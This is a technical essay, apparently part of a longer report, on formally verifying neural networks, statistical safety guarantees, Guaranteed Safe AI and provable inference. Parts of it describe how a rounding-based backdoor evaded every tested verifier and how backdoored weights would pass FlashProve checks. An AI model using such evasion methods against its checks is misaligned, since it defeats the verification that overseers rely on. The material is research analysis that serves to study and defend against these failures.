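A proof can cover a huge number of inputs. "The program never crashes" has an exact meaning, like the password rule, and Claude proved it for far more possible files than there are prompts here. But those proofs could rely on checks that programmers had written into the code.

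A trained model contains no line of code that keeps the password out of its replies. A verifier could try to cover many prompts at once by using, at each position, a single region that contains the numbers representing all 100,000 tokens. That region would be vastly larger than the regions of small image changes in the robustness benchmarks, and the verifier would have to compute bounds for it through dozens of attention layers, where bounds are already loose for small regions. If the verifier splits the region into pieces instead, it again has an enormous number of cases to check.

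The word "never" is also a problem. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, using probabilities from softmax, which are always above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every possible string has some chance of appearing, including the password, so the specification is false for every such model. The developer has to either make the chatbot always choose the token with the highest score or require only that the probability of printing K stay below some limit.

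### Guarantees from random samples

Chaudhary and colleagues take up the idea of a limit on probability. They created Lumos, a language for writing specifications of language models and of systems that also process images. They acknowledge that many desirable properties come from human ethics, which is "not inherently formal", and that nobody can test all prompts. They also think some failures are inevitable across so many inputs. If they are right, the property "no prompt ever leads to a harmful response" is probably false of current models, and even a perfect verifier could only refute it.

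A Lumos specification therefore describes a probability distribution over prompts and what counts as a good response. For example, it can link harmful questions of similar meaning in a network. The program follows the links at random and asks the model each question it reaches, which produces a conversation of repeated harmful questions on one subject. The property might be that the model gives no harmful answer in at least 99% of such conversations.

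The number of possible conversations hardly matters for a claim of this kind. Suppose the true share of safe conversations were below 99%. The chance of drawing 299 safe ones in a row would then be less than

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

So 299 random conversations without a failure are enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, whether there are a million possible conversations or $10^{100}$. (Standard methods also handle samples that contain some failures.)

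So far, the results mostly show models failing their specifications. Qwen-VL, a model that processes images and text, had at most a 10% chance of responding safely and correctly in scenarios where a car turns right in the rain. For Qwen-3 with 4 billion weights, the researchers combined random prompts with a tool that bounds the probability of a forbidden output across all the model's possible responses to one prompt. They found at least a 24% chance that the model would reveal private email information under attack. Both models are fairly small, and the specifications cover only specific driving scenes and one type of private data.

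These guarantees are much weaker than a proof about every input. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations, a failure rate of 1% means ten million failures. Supporting a rate of one in a million the same way would take about three million conversations without a failure. The guarantee also applies only to prompts drawn from the stated distribution, and attackers don't draw prompts at random. A person or a program still has to decide whether each response was harmful.

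Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless consider such statistical guarantees the strongest attainable for deployed models. They reject neural network verifiers here because these scale badly, lose too much precision and need weights that companies keep secret. An AI prover would not help much with Lumos, because the work consists of running the model on samples.

### What AI can do about specifications

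AI can now quickly translate a clear description into formal syntax, so people have little reason to keep doing it by hand. Leading language models wrote correct Lumos programs without seeing any examples in the prompt.

AI-written specifications often go wrong even for ordinary software, where a right answer exists. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, in which specifications written by language models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other language models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures. The researchers could count the failures because they knew what the programs were supposed to do, but if an AI drafts a formal definition of "harmful advice", there is no agreed formal meaning to compare it with.

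Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more promising use, having AI systems criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates conflict. Suppose one draft forbids any text that mentions a step in making a listed poison, and another forbids only complete instructions. An AI could point to a toxicology lecture that the first draft bans and the second permits. This would probably expose many bad drafts before anyone relied on them. But somebody still has to decide whether the lecture is acceptable. Making proofs easier to write doesn't settle that, because the decision depends on values, and a university and a police force may decide differently.

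### Specifications over a model of the world

Some researchers want to write specifications about events in the world instead of pixels or tokens. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only software that comes with a machine-checked proof that it complies with agreed rules. Such rules could apply to data centres, drones and the machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write the code and proofs, while people, with AI assistance, remain in charge of the specifications.

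This would not verify large networks, and they do not claim it would. They expect that the deployed software will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They also postpone specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with problems that are easier to state, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

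Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what effects an AI system's outputs have. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. Britain's research agency ARIA funds work of this kind, and its *Funded projects* introduces the teams in the Safeguarded AI programme.

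The world model makes some missing definitions unnecessary. For a self-driving car, it contains the positions of bodies and vehicles as numbers, so "the car hits nobody" can be specified with these numbers, without defining which images show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety can be easier to formalise for the whole car than for its image recognition. But someone must still model how often the camera system misses people, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

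Andrew Dickson criticized both proposals in 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's main objection, that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers used formal tools to check the lander's software, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anybody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Predicting what a new virus does to a person, for instance, would require simulating an entire human body.

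In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model just moves the problem, because its designers then have to convince everyone else that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly which dangers worry them and why those dangers would or would not arise.

Defenders of the scheme reply that a model can be useful without being complete, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model might only give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its exact value, and this is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. The same idea applies to the virus. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, it would be enough to compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any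 pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the body.

That is a good answer to Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation. But the predictions about proteins must still err on the safe side, which laboratory data can support but not prove. The test also covers only one danger, and DNA that codes for a toxin would need a different specification.

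Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

For ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The scheme's defenders therefore suggest giving guarantees for short periods and renewing them, with a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup system when the measurements no longer fit the model. This could work well for an electricity grid. But ε has to be estimated from observations, which provide little information about situations that a hostile AI creates for the first time.

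Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible to build, since the AI would need one to plan reliably. This is their weakest reply, because an attacker's model has to be right about only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a model that never underestimates the danger of any plan. The AI's own model might also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can read. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect those assumptions.

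Critics and defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree that safety is hard to specify formally for chatbots. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that natural language is such an open domain that "formally specifying safety seems intractable." A model that errs on the safe side would have to allow for everything a reader might do with a text, so it would forbid almost any useful answer. The defenders instead recommend their approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the verifier can check each action an AI proposes without anyone having to prove anything about the network that proposed it.

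## What AI-written proofs can do for the software around a network

A neural network verifier's answers depend on several other programs. Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, and a converter writes it to a file. The verifier reads the file and searches for a proof. The deployed network runs on a graphics processor with code from another library. A bug in any of this software, including the verifier, can make a "proved" answer wrong for the network people actually use. But programmers wrote all of this software, and a proof can follow the reasoning behind it, so AI provers can work on it much as they do on file decoders and messaging apps.

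### How a certificate works

To confirm the answer "proved", a checker needs a certificate. When all the constraints are linear, the certificate is just a list of numbers. Take these two constraints:

$$x - y \ge 1, \qquad 2y - 2x \ge -1$$

No x and y satisfy both. To see this, multiply the first constraint by 2 and add the second:

$$2(x - y) + (2y - 2x) \ge 2 - 1$$

Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 ≥ 1. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear constraints has no solution. The multipliers for inequalities can't be negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality. With thousands of constraints, a solver may need a long time to find the multipliers, but a checker only has to multiply and add.

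A ReLU network isn't linear, so the verifier needs one list of multipliers for each case in its search. The small network with two ReLUs took three cases. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier assumes that y is at least 2.5 and derives a contradiction in each case:

| Case | Constraints | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ off | $1 - x_1 \ge 0$, $\;1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $\;(x_1 - x_2)/2 - 1.5 \ge 0$ | 1, 1, 2 | $-1 \ge 0$ |
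| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on | $1 - x_1 \ge 0$, $\;2x_1 - 2.5 \ge 0$ | 4, 2 | $-1 \ge 0$ |
| $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off | $1 - x_1 \ge 0$, $\;1 - x_2 \ge 0$, $\;x_1 + x_2 - 2.5 \ge 0$ | 2, 2, 2 | $-1 \ge 0$ |

The last constraint in each row combines the assumption about y with the upper bound on y in that case. The others are the limits on the inputs.

The full certificate is a tree that splits on $h_1$, then splits the "on" branch again on $h_2$. Each of the three resulting branches ends in a list of multipliers. The checker computes the sum at the end of each branch. It also confirms that every split includes both cases, since a certificate that left one out would prove nothing.

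The tree therefore grows with the solver's search. Forty copies of the small network side by side needed 3.5 billion cases. Even if each case stored only one eight-byte number for each of the 80 ReLUs, the certificate would take about 2.2 terabytes. An AI prover could translate it into Lean, but the kernel would have to check 3.5 billion cases.

### A proved checker for Marabou

Marabou, the successor to the verifier Reluplex, can produce certificates of this kind. It already had a C++ checker, but nobody had proved the checker correct, and its arithmetic rounded. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program they proved correct is also the one that runs.

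The theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. The proof starts at the leaves of the tree. If a counterexample satisfied all the constraints at a leaf, every equation would contribute zero to the weighted sum and every inequality would contribute zero or more, so the sum could not be negative. But the checker has confirmed that it is negative. The proof then shows that any input allowed before a split is allowed in at least one of the two halves. By induction, the tree covers every input.

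This argument uses only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which says that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half says that such multipliers always exist when there is no solution. If the harder half were false, the checker might reject some true results, but it would still never accept a false one. The proof of the easy half, with its supporting lemmas, took nearly 200 lines.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a network that predicts vehicle collisions and on a robot controller. They chose these benchmarks because Marabou can solve many of the questions quickly.

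| | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to solve a question | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Average time for the proved checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

Both checkers accepted every certificate tested. The tests covered only certificates under 5 megabytes, which left out 17 from the first benchmark and 33 from the second. The researchers also switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, because Farkas' lemma alone does not justify the bounds those optimisations produce.

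The proved checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou and about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first benchmark. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to exact arithmetic and partly to simple data structures that made the proof easier. Someone could rewrite the checker with faster data structures and have an AI redo the proof. If the new version matched the speed of the C++ checker, the total time per question on the first benchmark would fall from about 30 seconds to 5.4 seconds. The remaining time is Marabou's search, which a better checker does not shorten.

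One could also try to prove the verifier itself correct. Desmartin and colleagues thought this nearly infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. That may be too pessimistic after the large AI-written proofs of autumn 2026. But certificates have another advantage, because the proof about the checker stays valid when the verifier changes. Developers can optimise the verifier every week, or let an AI rewrite it, and if it then wrongly reports a property as proved, the certificate will fail the check.

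### Checking the right network

A correct certificate can still apply to the wrong network. Some converters export a model by running it once on a sample input and recording the operations it performs. If the model's code brightens dark photographs before classifying them, but the sample photograph is bright, the exported file will have no brightening step. A verifier that reads this file may prove something about dark photographs that is false of the original model.

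George and colleagues built TorchLean to close gaps like this. Users define a network in Lean and use the same definition to train it, run it and prove things about it. Outside solvers can still do the hard search. A certificate from α,β-CROWN, for example, contains a range for each neuron and the lines that bound each ReLU. A checker written in Lean recomputes the steps and accepts only bounds that match its own calculation.

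Lean covers some parts of this process much better than others:

| Part | Status in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Sizes of the layers | Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together |
| Gradients used in training | Proved correct in exact arithmetic for supported operations |
| Interval bounds | Core rules proved sound |
| 32-bit rounding | Core operations modelled in Lean; agreement with the actual chip is a separate assumption |
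| Outside solvers | Not proved; Lean checks the certificates they produce |
| File converters | Not proved |
| Code for graphics processors | Not proved; agreement with the Lean definition is tested or assumed |

An AI prover could in principle move more rows of this table into Lean. TorchLean's proofs about attention are an example of what that would achieve. They show that a faster way of organising the attention calculation gives the same result as the textbook formula. This is valuable for anyone who runs a transformer, but it does not tighten the loose bounds that attention causes.

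George and colleagues ran TorchLean on examples of many modern designs, including GPT-type language models, but they proved robustness only for small networks. One is a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and 640 weights. It has no ReLUs, so the proof doesn't need to be split into cases. The network classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker confirmed that 318 are robust at ε = 0.02, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds each.

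On 30 harder questions about digit classifiers, Lean's own interval bounds proved none and its CROWN bounds proved 6. An outside α-CROWN solver proved 13. Lean can confirm the solver's results by replaying its certificates, but this adds no results beyond those the solver found. In this test, the Lean program also used ordinary fast arithmetic, which the kernel cannot reason about, so even the checked results depend on an assumption about rounding.

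Modelling the rounding exactly is possible but slow. In one experiment, a short refinement stage for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### When rounding makes a true theorem useless

Computers usually store the numbers in a network with limited precision. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ (16,777,217) and rounds it to $2^{24}$. A program that adds from left to right gets

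$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0$$

With 64-bit numbers the answer is 1, which is exact. The order of operations matters too, since a 32-bit program that computes $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gets 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs they process together.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this sum into a backdoor by giving an ordinary digit classifier a neuron that computes it. The classifier behaves normally when the neuron outputs 1 and gives wrong answers when it outputs 0. The classifier read 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

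Other versions behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one of them classified 0.11% of digits correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at once.

The researchers then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including β-CROWN, the case-splitting method behind α,β-CROWN. For each set-up, they chose a network with a backdoor that activates at a precision other than the verifier's own. All ten set-ups missed this backdoor and certified as robust images that the network would misread once deployed. All ten detected the easiest order-based backdoor, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest, although none of the eight environments in the study triggered that one.

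Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because the computer rounds when it runs the network and so calculates a different function from the one verified. In exact arithmetic, the sum is 1 and the backdoor stays closed. The network described by the formula is therefore robust, and Desmartin and colleagues' exact checker would be right to accept a certificate of its robustness.

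Attackers deliberately sabotage these networks, knowing something about how the victim will run them. Szász and colleagues do not show how often rounding breaks a proof about an honestly trained network, where the differences from rounding are usually tiny. However, they cite a study in which reordering additions was enough to create inputs that a network misclassifies.

A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the precision and order of every operation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations and rounding rules as the network. AI provers are well suited to checking whether a program adds its numbers in a fixed order, which is an ordinary software question. Someone would first need a formal model of the graphics processor, like the model of Arm processors that Google DeepMind used for Signal.

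If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. Whether or not the order varies, a bound that accounts for rounding has to be slightly wider than one that ignores it, so proofs about the deployed network are a little harder to get than proofs about the formula, though more trustworthy.

### Proving which model answered

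Someone who sends a prompt to a chatbot over the internet can't see which model replies. A company that routes requests to different models might have used a cheaper one, or an attacker might have changed the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes how FlashProve works in two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. For each reply, the provider then computes a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, which keeps chosen inputs secret, in this case the weights.

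Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one graphics processor (GPU) proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest allowed, is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The only earlier proof for the same model was much slower, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

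FlashProve can prove a reply after the model has given it, so an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead of every reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would add between 7% and 9.5% to the GPU time. If the provider had secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, 299 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing this.

FlashProve covers a model with about 2,900 times as many weights as VGG16, the largest network in the verification benchmarks described earlier. It can do this because it proves a much easier kind of statement. For a prompt x and a reply y, it proves

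$$f(x) = y$$

whereas a neural network verifier has to prove something about f(x) for every allowed x.

With a single prompt, every value inside the network is one number, so FlashProve does not have to bound ranges or split cases. The amount of work depends on the length of one calculation, not on how many other prompts are possible.

For the same reason, the proof shows that the model ran correctly without showing that it behaved well. If the committed model reveals a password or gives a wrong medical dose, FlashProve can still prove that the output came from that model. A backdoor that an attacker trained into the weights before the provider committed to them would pass every check.

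Correct execution is still worth proving, partly because the proof makes other evidence more useful. An outside evaluator can test a model with thousands of prompts, but the results mean little to users if the provider then serves a different model. A commitment would let users confirm that they are getting the tested model. Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use proofs of correct execution to enforce rules about which models a provider may run.

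### AI-written proofs about the proof system

AI's contribution to FlashProve fits its record on ordinary software. Claude helped build the system, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean. These include soundness, meaning a cheating provider has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted, and zero knowledge, meaning the provider's proof reveals nothing about the weights.

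Other projects suggest that AI provers can handle this kind of cryptography. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal had Claude formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The theorems rested on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for a thorough review. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code in commercial use from the language Rust into Lean, where AI provers worked on the correctness proofs.

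Some gaps remain between FlashProve's proofs and its code. The release contains two proof checkers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ meant for daily use. Lean guarantees that the slow checker accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The fast checker gave the same results as the slow one on every test. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to read the Lean statements.

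The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. The checker should reject a bad proof whatever program produced it, so this does not endanger soundness. But a bug in the program could leak information about the weights, and no checker would detect the leak.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar warning about mathematics. OpenAI had released 722 papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post argues that Lean code is valuable evidence, but that readers need to run some tests before they rely on AI-written code, and that in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

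### Trusting an answer and obtaining one

AI provers can make all of this software more reliable at a price human experts could not match. For example, a checker that was proved correct and modelled the rounding could have rejected the 19 CIFAR-100 proofs by NNV that the organisers of the 2025 competition counted as wrong. It could also have turned NNV's sound proofs into theorems.

Even the best tool in 2026 left 40 of that benchmark's questions open. Those 40 have no certificate to check, and a machine-checked proof that the tool itself is correct would not produce one.

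## Whether AI could find shorter proofs or faster verification algorithms

If an AI prover can work out why a network has a property, it may be able to write a proof far shorter than a solver's list of cases. It might also invent a better algorithm, which would make every later verification faster. Either would undermine the claim that easier proof writing does not reduce solver time or tighten loose bounds. This is the strongest objection to the argument so far, and AI's 2026 results in mathematics are a reason to take it seriously.

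### One lemma instead of 3.5 billion cases

In the earlier example of forty copies of the small network side by side, a verifier that splits neurons needs 3.5 billion cases to prove that the outputs add up to at most 100. A prover that uses the repetition can replace those cases with one lemma, that each copy outputs at most 2. The lemma follows from the inequalities $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$, and it implies that the forty outputs add up to at most 80.

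The lemma works just as well for four hundred copies. The checker also has to confirm that the network consists of separate copies, which means looking once at each of the 6,400 weights between the 80 inputs and the 80 ReLUs. An AI prover could easily find this proof, because the only insight needed is that the copies do not interact. A simple program can detect that by tracing which weights are zero.

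But training rarely produces weights of exactly zero. Suppose each zero weight between two copies were instead 0.01 or −0.01. Every ReLU would also receive 78 inputs from other copies, which could shift its own input by up to 0.78. Over 80 ReLUs, these shifts could add up to 62.4, so the bound rises from 80 to 142.4 and no longer proves the property. Adding up the shifts this way proves the property only if the stray weights are no larger than about 0.0032 in magnitude.

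A second idea repairs the proof. If the signs of the stray weights are random, no single input can push all 80 ReLUs up by the full amount. The prover can compute the norm of the matrix of stray weights, which is the most it can stretch any list of numbers, measured by ordinary Euclidean length. For random signs the norm is about 0.179. The 80 inputs have a length of at most $\sqrt{80}$, so the 80 shifts have a length of at most $0.179\sqrt{80}$, and 80 numbers with that length add up to at most

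$$\sqrt{80} \times 0.179\sqrt{80} \approx 14.3$$

The new bound is 94.3, which is below 100.

So insight can outperform search by an enormous factor, but in this case the structure was known in advance and the irregular part was one layer deep.

### Why some true properties have no short proof

However clever an AI prover becomes, it probably cannot find a short proof for every true property of every ReLU network, because some of those proofs probably do not exist. The reason comes from the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, and the argument has four steps:

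1. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If there is one, short evidence can show it, namely the counterexample itself.
2. "The property holds" is the opposite answer to the same question. That makes it coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose negative answers have short evidence, and every one of them can be translated into a question of this form about a network.
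3. Suppose every true property had a Lean proof that the kernel could check in time polynomial in the size of the network. Then "the property holds" would always have short evidence too, namely the Lean proof.
4. By the translation in step 2, every problem in coNP would then have short evidence for its positive answers. That would mean NP = coNP.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, although nobody has proved it. If they differ, then for any polynomial limit on proof length, some network has a true property whose shortest proof exceeds the limit. This applies to any proof system with an efficient checker, not only Lean. A better search would not help, because no proof of that property within the limit would exist.

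But the theorem does not identify which networks are hard or show that trained networks are among them. The networks that encode logic puzzles are artificial. Verifiers now answer every benchmark question about the aircraft networks.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that small random changes to a network's weights do not remove the hard cases. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially constructed problems but fast once a little random noise is added to them. The result for networks may not apply to trained ones, which differ from worst-case networks with noise added.

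If NP ≠ coNP, the theorem therefore rules out an AI prover that always finds a short proof, but not one that usually does.

### The refuted hypothesis about 3-SAT

In October 2026 AI systems did find a better algorithm for one of the central problems in computer science. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes

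$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps for n variables and m clauses, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain. The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. A Claude research model found its core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies also have Lean versions of their proofs.

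This is the best evidence against treating the limits of today's solvers as permanent. But 3-SAT is still NP-complete, because a computer can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as 3-SAT, regardless of how fast the best algorithm for 3-SAT is. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm does not show that P = NP. The argument about NP and coNP did not use ETH, so it is unaffected.

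Theorems that assumed ETH did lose their support, and some of these concern networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied the question of whether a ReLU network's output is positive for some input. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description N bits long, known algorithms take about

$$N^{(\ell - 1)d}$$

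steps. The paper proved that no algorithm could make the exponent grow more slowly than $(\ell + d)^2$, because such an algorithm would also solve a certain logic problem faster than ETH allows. With ETH false, that is no longer a contradiction. The lower bound may still be true, however. As Fortnow and Gasarch point out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Somebody would now have to find either a faster algorithm or another proof that none exists.

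Such bounds are also a poor guide to running times in practice. One aircraft network has five inputs, six layers of ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, which take about 400,000 bits to store. The formula gives more than $10^{160}$ steps for questions about this network that real verifiers settle in seconds or minutes.

One obstacle to using the new 3-SAT algorithm in a verifier is that translating a network into a 3-SAT formula adds many variables. Fortnow and Gasarch note that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for the same reason. A formula for an aircraft network needs variables for the bits of every intermediate number. At only 100 variables per weight, it would have 1.3 million variables. The new running time would then be about $2^{1{,}250{,}000}$, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant. By comparison, a verifier that split all 300 of the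 network's ReLUs would face at most $2^{300}$ cases.

The other obstacle is that the algorithm saves time only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that even the faster version tries every possibility when the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Running the algorithm on a real network would therefore amount to exhaustive search.

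Later versions of the algorithm may have better settings. In Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow mentions discussions about making the algorithm practical but predicts that it will never beat CDCL, the method that working SAT solvers use. Fortnow also admits to having underestimated how soon AI would find proofs on its own. But the prediction about CDCL has a concrete basis, because the algorithm saves time only beyond $2^{131071}$ variables. For now, AI has found an algorithm that is better in theory but does not make verification any faster.

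### Compact proofs

A more direct version of the objection is that a proof could be shorter if it used an understanding of the particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on very small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. A compact proof uses that algorithm to prove something about the network with much less work than checking every case.

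Each transformer had a single attention layer and no ReLUs, and had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, answered an average of 99.92% of the possible inputs correctly. The property to prove was a lower bound on this accuracy. It is easy to specify because the correct output for every input is well defined.

There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can find the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the models function. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The model then copies what it has attended to, which is usually the largest number.

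The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number in the sequence, the paper proves that if the model answers correctly whenever the remaining places contain only copies of these two and one other number, it also answers correctly when those places contain a mixture of other numbers. So the proof only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers, and there are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, ways to choose those. The proof also assumes the worst order instead of checking every order.

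Shorter proofs avoid even these triples. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and allow for the worst possible error. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies in all. The following results are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
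| Avoid checking triples | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of one minor part of the model | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This result supports the objection. The reduction came from an explanation of how attention behaves, without a faster solver.

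Going from the third row to the fourth doubles the loss of tightness, for a reason that also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose f = y and g = z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The smallest value of f + g is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −10, for a bound of −10, because it lets y be 0 in f and 10 in g. The better strategy moves the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − y, into f. Then f becomes 0.5 whatever y is, and what remains of g is at least −0.5, so the bound is exactly 0. An AI prover could discover tricks like this, and a single trick doubled the accuracy that the proof could guarantee.

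### Errors with no structure

The proofs became weak where the explanation of the network was incomplete. One matrix in the attention calculation consists almost entirely of a single pattern, which measures how large a number is and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The matrix is a product of four others, so one way to keep the proof short is to approximate each of the four by its main pattern and bound the remainder. But Gross and colleagues found that assuming the remainders combine in the worst possible way makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing.

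Multiplying out the matrices shows that the leftover errors mostly do not accumulate, but this takes the computation the short proof was meant to avoid. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors stay small, because the errors have no structure. If so, a more intelligent prover would not find one.

Later work improved the explanations but had the same problem. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to add numbers on a clock face. Earlier researchers had left the ReLU layer of these networks unexplained. Yip and colleagues showed that the ReLUs approximate an integral by adding up many small pieces, which let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to the layer's size.

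Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had offered competing explanations of how such networks work, but neither explanation could be used to prove a useful level of accuracy. Wu and colleagues combined the two into a new explanation and used it to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, three times as fast as running the network on every pair. More than half of the networks still had no such guarantee, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

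These studies weaken one premise of the argument, that people write almost no proofs when they verify networks, because the researchers wrote the explanations and proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), for which Gross is a contact author, calls this manual work the key bottleneck to applying compact proofs to larger models. If labour were the only obstacle, AI provers could make compact proofs easier to write, as they have done for proofs about software.

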